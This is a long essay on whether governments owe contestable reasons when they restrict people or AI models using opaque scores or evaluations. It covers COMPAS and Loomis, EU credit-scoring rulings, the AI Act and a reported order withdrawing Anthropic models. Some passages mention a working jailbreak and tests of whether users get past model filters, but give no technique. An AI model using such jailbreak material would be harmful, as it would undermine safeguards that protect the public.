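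He finds this reasoning in the Supreme Court's decisions, especially *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern whose owner they suspected of dealing heroin. They patted down every customer and found heroin on Ventura Ybarra. The Court ruled the search unlawful because the officers had known nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez believes the result would have been the same even if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's weekday customers had links to drugs. He admits, though, that the justices may just have doubted that presence in the tavern predicted much. Berman (2020) supports his broader reading in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*. She writes that courts have consistently considered evidence of statistical likelihood too unindividualised when humans produced it, although commentators have argued about this for decades.

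This does not rule out instruments that their users do not understand. A traffic officer can rely on a radar gun, and a court can usually accept a trained drug dog's reaction, because someone can examine the circumstances and judge whether the instrument is probably wrong. One court discounted a well-trained dog's alert mostly because of sweltering heat and an unfamiliar situation. The Contraband Detector gives an address but nothing to check it against. An AI evaluation that uses a second model to mark answers is more like the dog than the detector, if the evaluator keeps the answers and lets someone compare them with the marks.

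Explanations also confine officials to lawful grounds. A detector might find weapons very accurately by giving weight to race, religion or membership of a political group. The Constitution would still limit the use of those facts, but a judge who sees only an address could not enforce the limit. Brennan-Marquez adds what he calls the "other side of the story" principle, which holds that if someone's conduct looks lawful, the state should have to show why its suspicion is more convincing than the best innocent account the person could give. He also expects officials to behave better when they know they will have to explain themselves.

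Requiring an explanation can make decisions less accurate. If police carried out 100 searches based on the detector alone, they would enter about 20 innocent households. If they relied instead on suspicions they could explain, and these were right only 60% of the time, they would enter 40. Someone who wants to protect the innocent needs a good reason to prefer the second policy. Brennan-Marquez accepts that accuracy and explanation can conflict, and that machines could in theory handle the many cases that raise no question beyond accuracy, but he argues that we cannot be sure in advance which cases those are. This is reasonable for police searches, but it becomes harder to accept as the number of additional mistakes grows.

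*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a published response to Brennan-Marquez, accepts that probable cause involves more than probability but rejects his claim that machines can't provide the necessary explanations. According to its abstract, his hypothetical detector "obscures several flaws in the reasoning". This objection has some force, since he designed the detector to be impossible to understand. Many real tools, including the COMPAS violence scale, are simple enough that a defence lawyer who had the weights could argue about whether youth should count so heavily against the client.

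### Being able to answer

Brennan-Marquez is mostly concerned with how judges supervise the police. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the person affected by a decision. She recalls Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. He could not avoid punishment by obeying the rules, because he didn't know what they were, and he could not appeal, because he had nothing to appeal against. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to the people in charge, adapt one's behaviour to their rules and hold them to account for mistakes.

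Vredenburgh argues that this ability is especially important in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically leave. A benefits claimant, for example, cannot switch to another welfare department. She says such institutions owe people the relevant rule, the main reasons for applying it, and an account of what people generally have to do to get a different result. Evidence that something went wrong is a poor substitute for this information. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, kept being rejected for jobs he was qualified to do, and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position do not have a father with legal training, so Vredenburgh would give them free expert advisers.

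Vredenburgh doesn't think the right usually requires officials to reveal their motives or reconstruct every step of a calculation. For example, the Australian government used software to accuse welfare recipients of having been overpaid. The software assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, which was false for anyone with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had made the method public, people could correct false debts without an explanation of how the software had processed their own case. For complicated algorithms, Vredenburgh would accept a simpler approximation of the rules, as long as it is accurate enough to use. But where an institution distributes serious harms, or benefits people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply.

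Winmill asked for more than this in Idaho. He wanted participants to know which factors had changed their own budgets, not just how the method worked in general. For a simple formula the difference is small, because people can do the calculation themselves with the formula and their own assessments. For a complicated model the difference may be large, and a rule that approximates it may not reveal the mistake in one person's file. Supporters of contestable reasons therefore agree that a score alone is inadequate, but they don't agree on what must accompany it.

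### Credit scores in Europe

European judges have had to be more precise about this because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people rights over automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the affected person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

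In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. On that view, the applicant would have been unable to get a full explanation from either, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had no decision to explain.

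The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Under this ruling, an organisation cannot always escape responsibility by leaving the final decision to somebody else. It is less clear how much influence counts as strong, particularly when a human official has other evidence and considers it seriously.

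*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what the agency must then explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. To give an example that is not the Court's, the agency might tell her that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

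With this kind of explanation, the customer knows which facts to check and what to change. She doesn't learn whether missed payments are a good measure of creditworthiness, which Vredenburgh would also want her to know. But the Court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision, so the agency has to give her accurate information that she can use to contest it.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that such a general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Villasenor and Foggo recommend something similar for American sentencing, where a judge can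 let the defence examine an algorithm under a protective order that forbids wider disclosure. They would also require the operator to save a copy of the algorithm and data used for each assessment, because software that keeps learning may have changed by the time of an appeal. These arrangements weaken the claim that a company must choose between keeping its secrets and treating the people it scores fairly.

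### Restricting an AI model under EU law

The GDPR protects human beings, so an AI developer could not use it to challenge a restriction on a model. The EU's AI Act does give developers procedural rights. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Before requesting any measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make safety commitments the provider offers in that dialogue legally binding.

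Article 94 sets out how the Commission must treat the provider. It borrows Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a law that governs inspections of ordinary products, from toys to machinery. Adapted to AI models, the rules work like this:

- The measure must state the exact grounds on which it is based.
- The authority must communicate it without delay and tell the provider what remedies are available and by when.
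- The provider must have a chance to be heard beforehand, with at least 10 working days to respond.
- If the matter is too urgent for that, the provider must be heard as soon as possible afterwards, and the authority must promptly review the measure.

Article 18 lets an authority delay the hearing in urgent cases, but it makes no such exception to the duty to state exact grounds, even when the authority acts overnight. A hearing takes time, whereas an official who has good grounds for an emergency measure should already know what they are. The rules also have a basis in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Mashaw (2012) quotes. Article 41 gives people a hearing before an adverse individual measure, access to their file and a decision with reasons. Access to the file is subject to legitimate confidentiality, so people entitled to reasons may still not see everything in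 it.

The Commission's powers under Article 93 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have used them to restrict any model by early October, so nobody knows how exact the grounds must be in practice. A provider would want the prompts, the model's answers and the marking method, because without them it could dispute a failed test only in general terms. If the Commission considers a working jailbreak too dangerous to put in a formal decision, it could send the jailbreak confidentially to the provider, which already has the model and needs the details to fix it.

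### Reasons made up afterwards, and whether there is a right to them

An official can decide on a hunch and then look for respectable-sounding reasons to defend the decision. Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, notes that legal "realists" have long doubted whether the reasons officials give in public have much effect. Brennan-Marquez gives an example from New York, where police officers often justified stopping people by reporting "furtive movements". One officer explained at trial that this could include changing direction, walking in a certain way or getting a little nervous. An explanation this broad can justify stopping almost anyone, and a statistical tool might well be less arbitrary.

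But the judge in the New York case could use the officers' explanation against them. She observed that if they considered such behaviour suspicious, it was no surprise that the stops so rarely uncovered a crime. If they had reported only that a machine had selected the person, she would have had less to criticise. A stated reason can be useful even if it was not the real motive, because other people can check whether it is true and good enough. If an official dislikes a developer but gives a true and sufficient reason for withdrawing its model, the withdrawal may still be justified. When the worry is bias, Vredenburgh recommends looking for patterns across many decisions. American regulators, for example, treat it as a warning sign when an employer selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.

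Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *No right to an explanation*. They consider three rights: a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power must be justifiable to everyone, and a right to a general account of an automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing what people really want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more from automated decisions than from comparable policies based on social or natural science. They concede that only an explanation would catch some unjustified decisions, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

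The argument is strong if the goal is a correct result. Houston could have hired an independent statistician to recalculate disputed scores, and Santos might have got his job rating corrected without understanding the equations. Regular audits would also have helped teachers who never thought to complain. For many low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement a person sees, insisting on a personal explanation would be silly when a good audit is available.

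However, the exception that Karlan and Kugelberg concede applies to many restrictions. A statistician can confirm that the software processed Santos's data correctly, but Santos may be the only person who knows that some of the pupils listed under his name were in another class. An auditor of Idaho's software would not know that an assessor had misunderstood K.W.'s needs. The affected person has information that the expert lacks, but needs to know the grounds for the restriction to see which of that information is relevant. It is therefore better to both hire an expert and give reasons than to do only one.

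The comparison with science policy also leaves out the difference between general rules and individual measures. When a government sets a pollution limit, the whole industry must follow it and can oppose it through politics. When a government singles out one teacher, prisoner or company, the target has few allies and the government has more opportunity to act on a grudge. American due process law has long required more procedure for decisions about particular parties. This difference supports a duty on governments to give a party they restrict reasons it can contest. It doesn't establish that everyone has a right to an explanation of every algorithm, but this section's view needs only the narrower duty.

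The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fails this test even if the models were as dangerous as officials believed, because Lutnick's letter named one company and gave it no finding it could check or answer. Urgency might have excused the lack of a hearing on 12 June, but it doesn't explain why the letter left out the reasons for the order. The two weeks of talks that followed could not fully make up for the omission unless officials told Anthropic exactly what they had found and why it justified withdrawing both models.

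## The view that an opaque score may be used within limits

Under a middle position, officials may use an opaque score, but only within limits. The best-known example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in the case of Eric Loomis. The court upheld his sentence even though nobody in the courtroom where he received it, including the judge, could have explained how COMPAS had scored him.

People who hold this position disagree about what the limits should be. Some would allow an opaque score as long as it doesn't decide the case, because the defendant can still contest the other reasons for the decision. Others care more about whether the score is right than about how much weight it gets. They compare it to a drug that doctors prescribe because trials have shown it is effective, even though they don't know how it works.

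### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors believed Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He said he drove it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges. The prosecution dropped the other three, which concerned the shooting and the guns, on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The judge's file included a COMPAS report that rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

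The same file contained a warning from Wisconsin's corrections department that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

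Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that Horne could not know whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them.

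### The three objections

Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge had denied a defendant due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison "imperfect". Horne and Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

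This answer does not address Citron's complaint that Loomis could check his record but not how much it counted toward his score. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argues that the court misapplied its precedents and gave defendants no real protection.

His next objection was that COMPAS describes groups, while Wisconsin law entitles each defendant to an individual sentence. The justices agreed that it describes groups. They quoted the corrections department's statement that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. They wrote that such a score would raise due process problems if it were the determinative factor in sentencing. But they thought a judge who considers it alongside everything else has more information and can disagree with it. The department expects its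 staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

Loomis also objected that the score took his sex into account. Because the formula is secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. Loomis contended that COMPAS treats being male as a cause of crime, whereas the state said it only compares men with other men. The court decided that this disagreement didn't matter, since men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. It added that Loomis had not shown that Horne actually relied on gender, which was hard to prove when neither side could say how gender had affected the score. Loomis had not brought a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which American courts usually apply to sex discrimination, so the ruling leaves open whether the score violated it.

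### What the court allowed and forbade

The court did not give judges a free hand. They may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the conditions of probation, and to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in the decision about community supervision. A judge who considers the score must also explain what other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Finally, any file that contains a COMPAS report must list these limits and warn the judge that:

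- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
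- the developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

Horne had not seen most of these warnings, because the court wrote them three years after he sentenced Loomis. The justices upheld his decision because he had "essentially" given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had made that ruling easier by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

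The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to keep apart. Horne used the scores as one reason for ruling out probation for Loomis, and the alternative was prison. A judge who decides, partly from a score, that someone is too dangerous to supervise in the community is then also using the score to help decide whether to imprison him.

The meaning of "determinative" is also a problem. If the other reasons would have led to the same sentence, the score was unnecessary, but if they would have led to a shorter one, the score determined the difference. Suppose a judge thinks the file would justify anything from four to six years and chooses six rather than four because of a high score. She can truthfully give independent reasons that support six years, even though the score added two years to the sentence. The problem is much smaller when the score can only help the defendant, as when a judge uses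 a low score to keep someone out of prison.

Besides, the other reasons may not be independent of the score. The court noted that COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Horne's own reasons for refusing probation also depended largely on it. Loomis's earlier arrests therefore counted against him twice, first when Horne read the file and again when he took the high COMPAS score as confirmation, although a score based on the same arrests is not independent confirmation.

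Two of the justices who agreed with the result wrote separately to tighten the rule. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She thought a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other factors, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She also thought that her own court had not understood COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get." The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about it.

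### Doubt without a measure

The written warnings tell a judge to doubt the score but not how much. This is the main criticism in the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*. For example, the warning about minority offenders mentions that studies have "raised questions" but doesn't name the studies or describe their findings. One was an analysis of Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis, but a judge who knew the figures and Northpointe's reply could at least form a view of how seriously to take the problem. Given only the warning, the judge might ignore the score completely or not adjust it at all, and either would be consistent with the warning.

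It is also unclear whether a judge who has read a score can limit its influence on her decision. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected that a high score would still make the minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. The court relies on its warnings to keep judges from giving scores undue weight, so its ruling depends on an empirical question, how far judges follow scores and warnings in practice.

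A more useful warning would contain numbers, such as the share of Wisconsin defendants with a given score whom police later rearrested. The court could not require this because nobody had done the study. It limited the score's role partly because it didn't know how accurate the score was. If someone had shown that COMPAS was very accurate, some of those limits would be harder to defend.

### The case for accuracy

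*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) provides some of the strongest evidence that refusing to use a good score harms people. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 decisions by New York City judges about whether to release people before trial. They trained a program to use the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The program combined many decision trees, so nobody could easily follow how it reached a particular prediction.

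Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because the records show whether defendants came back to court only for those whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges are much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Since the lenient judges had in fact released all these people, the records showed what each of them did.

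The stricter judges had jailed more people than the lenient ones, which prevented some missed court dates. If they had followed the program's ranking, they could have prevented as many with 48.2% of the extra detentions, or prevented 75.8% more with the same number of extra detentions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated the effect of having the program rank every defendant in the city. It could reduce missed court dates by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The lower figure in each range rests on the worst-case assumption that everyone the judges jailed would have failed to appear.

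The results from Kleinberg and colleagues, who were not arguing for secrecy, show how a ban on opaque scores might harm defendants. If judges jail 10,000 people, even the cautious estimate implies that 1,850 of them could have been released without increasing the number of missed court dates. Those people would probably prefer to be released, even if their detention would have been better explained.

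One possible reply is that judges have other aims. A judge might release a risky defendant because he has a child to look after, which the program doesn't take into account. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested this kind of defence on the same number of New York decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model of someone who weighs each outcome by its probability. Different aims therefore can't easily excuse all the judges' apparent mistakes. But the program might not do better by every aim a judge could properly have, and the estimates assume that judges would follow its recommendations.

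London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has long accepted treatments because they work, even when no one knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that had convincing theories behind them but were useless or worse. London concludes that it is a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, and that regulators should insist on careful testing for a particular use.

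The last condition matters because a prediction can be accurate and still be dangerous to act on. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, but only because the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the program to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the program's rules. Testing the program against old records would have confirmed the rule about asthma, so a test of accuracy has to resemble the decision people will make with the tool.

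London's comparison also leaves out that a patient can refuse a drug, which her doctor prescribes to help her, whereas Loomis could not refuse the score that the state used against him at sentencing.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

People who accept a judge's intuition but demand an explanation from software may be inconsistent, as Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that people often don't know why they made a decision and give plausible explanations that are not the real cause. When a judge explains a sentence, we want reasons in ordinary terms, such as the defendant's record or the harm to the victim, and we don't ask how her brain produced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should ask software for the same kind of reasons, and that demanding an account of its inner workings is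 a stricter standard than necessary.

This is a good argument against requiring disclosure of every weight in a complicated model, but a poor one for accepting a score without explanation. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without "an explained judicial reasoning process" makes a legal error that an appeal court can correct. Horne would have made this error if he had told Loomis that he was high risk and refused to say why. Loomis's COMPAS report contained a score and a list of answers, with no indication of which answers mattered most. Holding COMPAS to the same standard as a human judge would therefore require more than Northpointe disclosed.

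### Accuracy as a legal duty

Canadian prison law requires the government to check that its scores are accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy or the risk of further violent or sexual crime. Their developers had tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. Officials had considered scores from some of the tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted trips out of prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

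Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the government argued before the Supreme Court that this duty covered only record-keeping, so the service had to record a test score correctly but did not have to find out whether the test worked. It also argued that a statistical score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only a stronger or weaker predictor. Seven of the nine judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that officials valued these tools because researchers can test them scientifically, which was all the more reason to make sure the results were accurate.

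Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, and he couldn't have. His own expert, Stephen Hart, thought some cultural bias was likely but could not tell whether it was slight or serious. It was enough that the service had known about credible doubts since 2000, could have researched them and hadn't. Ewert first complained in April 2000. In 2005 the service told him it was reviewing its tools, but there was no evidence that it ever finished the research. The Court ruled that to keep using the tools, the service had to at least study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the result, it might have to modify them or stop using them.

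The Court declared that the service had broken the law, but this did not overturn any decision about Ewert. His constitutional claims failed because uncertainty about a test doesn't show that the test is useless. Two judges dissented in part because they thought the statute concerned only accurate records and that Ewert should have challenged individual decisions instead.

*Ewert* requires a Canadian agency that knows of a serious doubt about its tool to investigate that doubt. Wisconsin had also failed to validate its tool for the people on whom officials used it, but *Loomis* required only a written caution to that effect. A prisoner benefits from the Canadian duty to investigate even if he could never follow the statistics himself. As with the Houston teachers, though, a study of the whole group would not reveal a mistake about one of its members.

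### Whether COMPAS is accurate enough

Researchers often measure a risk tool's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Tossing a coin would get 0.5, and a perfect tool would get 1. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a 2010 study for California's prison system in which COMPAS's general scale had an AUC of 0.70, the conventional minimum, and its violence scale fell below that. Three years before that study, researchers advising the same prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by its inmates. Northpointe reported better figures for a Michigan sample, 0.71 to 0.78, though Freeman points out that the company conducted that study itself.

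*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with ordinary people. Each of 400 participants recruited online read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, which gave their age, sex, charge and criminal record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. On average, they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The majority answer of 20 participants for each defendant was right 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

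Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But on three other datasets, algorithms predicted more accurately than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn straight away whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors, as real files do.

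Lin and colleagues therefore restore support for the claim that a statistical tool can improve on unaided judgement, but they do not show that the tool has to be opaque. The two-fact formula is also an algorithm, and a defendant could work out his own result by hand. Northpointe would need to show that COMPAS outperforms a formula like that, not just people.

Rudin (2019) generalises this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her example is a short set of rules that predicts arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

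- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and on the Broward County data it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin argues that this is to be expected, because when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and arrests, many different models usually predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She also warns against attaching a simplified explanation to an opaque model, because the explanation will sometimes be wrong about what the model did.

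Other research on reoffending mostly supports her view. Abrahamson cited a study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests together predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* reports that logistic regression, a fairly simple method that weights each fact, performs similarly to random forests, which combine many decision trees. For missed court dates, *Psychological AI* describes a method that selects a few facts, calculates a weight for each and rounds the weights, giving up precision to predict better.

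If an open tool predicts as well, secrecy doesn't help the defendant or the judge, though it may still be worth a lot to the company. The accuracy argument then supports an opaque score only where an open tool would predict less accurately, which may sometimes be the case. Kleinberg and colleagues used a complicated program, and Rudin's argument is weaker for images and text, where the raw data are millions of pixels or words instead of a few meaningful facts. But anyone asking a court to accept a secret tool should first have to test a simple, open one.

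### Evaluations of AI models

Under the Wisconsin rule, a government could restrict an AI model partly because of an evaluation result whose details it kept secret. It would have to give other grounds that were enough by themselves and say what it would have done without the result. Evidence that criminals had already used the model to break into hospitals might be enough. A second test with the same questions would not be independent, for the same reason that Loomis's arrest record did not corroborate his score. The evaluation report would also need cautions about what the evaluator had withheld, which version of the model it had tested and whether anyone had checked the test against real harm. Each caution should include a number or range where one exists, to avoid the weakness of the Wisconsin warnings.

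The June letter to Anthropic would fail this test because Lutnick gave no other grounds. Sacks's later claim that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak doesn't help much, since refusing would be serious only if the jailbreak itself was serious. The reported suspicion about a China-linked group would have been an independent ground, but the letter did not mention it.

A government that relied on accuracy instead could give less weight to other evidence, but it would have to show that its test predicts danger for the kind of model and use in question, and repeat that validation as models change. *Ewert* suggests, as a reasonable minimum, that an agency aware of a credible doubt about a test must investigate it if it can, or stop using the test. For example, a model that solves short hacking puzzles may fail against a company's defended network. Evaluators can check this by building a realistic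 network.

Rudin's advice to use a simpler model is not much help here, because nobody has an interpretable substitute for a large language model. But if an outsider can't follow an evaluation result, it is probably because the evaluator has withheld the tasks or the answers. London's argument applies to complexity that nobody knows how to remove, so withholding information needs a separate justification, such as the danger of publishing a working jailbreak.

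### Harms that have rarely or never occurred

A test of whether an AI model might help someone cause a catastrophe may have no past cases to validate it against. Calculating an AUC requires at least one case in which the harm occurred.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. Suppose companies have released 30 comparable models and none has caused a catastrophe. The risk per release could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, all similar enough to count as repetitions of the same trial. Successive AI models are not that similar, because developers make each one more capable than the last.

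Rarity also makes false alarms more common than true ones. Suppose one model in 1,000 would cause a disaster, and a test gives the right answer 95% of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. It would probably catch the dangerous one, but it would also flag about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. A model that failed the test would have only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it might still be sensible if the disaster were bad enough, but the official could not accurately describe the model as probably dangerous. Without any disasters to study, nobody would know either the proportion of dangerous models or the accuracy of the test.

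Restricting a model also makes it harder to learn whether the restriction was justified. If a government withdraws a model, nobody can observe what its users would have done with it, just as nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem for defendants by using hundreds of thousands of cases and judges who differed in leniency. That method isn't available for frontier models, because there are only a few of them and they aren't randomly assigned to strict and lenient governments.

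Evaluators can still validate parts of the argument. They can check whether a safeguard test predicts how often real users get past the filters, or run trials to see whether novices with the model complete a dangerous task more often than novices without it. They can also study smaller harms that happen often, such as fraud or minor break-ins, and extrapolate to larger ones. But a test that predicts minor break-ins may not predict an attack on a power grid. An agency that assumed it could do both would repeat the Canadian prison service's mistake of using a tool on a population for which no one had tested it.

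## The view that a danger may be acted on before it is proved or disclosed

An official who waits for proof that an AI model can help someone cause a catastrophe may get that proof only from the catastrophe. Some people conclude that a government may restrict a model before anyone has proved it dangerous, and that it may keep its evidence to itself. They use three arguments, which excuse different things:

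- Developers should have to show that their models are safe, as drug makers do, so the government doesn't have to prove danger.
- An urgent danger justifies a temporary measure on thin evidence.
- Publishing the grounds can spread the danger, so a government with good evidence may still have to hide some of it.

The argument for acting before a danger is proved is easily confused with the argument for keeping the evidence secret. Urgency can explain why an official acted overnight on weak evidence, but not why she is still withholding that evidence five months later.

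### Making the developer prove safety

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it. Congress passed such a law the next year, and since then drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. If the evidence leaves the government in doubt, the maker can't sell the drug.

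There are good reasons to treat AI developers the same way. The developer earns the profits, and it can produce evidence more cheaply than a government can because it has the model, the training records and the logs of what users do. If it can sell the model until someone proves it dangerous, it may prefer not to find out. Requiring it to demonstrate safety would make it run the tests.

A drug trial answers a fairly narrow question, about a known dose given to patients with a known disease, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have failed to bring it out. Just as 30 harmless releases can't rule out a risk of almost 10% per release, no realistic number of tests can show that a model is harmless in every use. The developer would therefore have to meet some lower standard, such as showing that its filters survived 500 hours of attack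 by experts, or that the model did no better than existing ones at a set of hacking tasks. Someone has to choose the standard and tell developers what it is so that they can show they meet it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also doesn't remove the government's duty to give reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration can decline to approve a drug without showing that it is dangerous, but it has to send the company a letter describing the specific deficiencies in its application. The company can then ask for a hearing.

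Congress has not put this burden on AI developers, and the president probably couldn't do so alone. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need support from an existing or new statute. Such a system might also conflict with the First Amendment if courts treat a model or its answers as speech, a question they have not settled. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the US Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film falls outside the First Amendment's protection and must get a quick decision from a judge. A court that applied this rule to AI models would put the burden back on the government.

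### How probable a danger has to be

The argument from urgency accepts that the government needs evidence and asks how much. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless model, and H the loss from leaving a dangerous one in use. If she restricts the model, she wastes C whenever it is harmless, so her expected loss is (1 − *p*)C. If she leaves it alone, her expected loss is *p*H. She should restrict it when

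*p*H > (1 − *p*)C, or equivalently when *p* > C/(C + H).

With H five times C, the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%. It falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

| H compared with C | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 90.9% |
| Equal | 50% |
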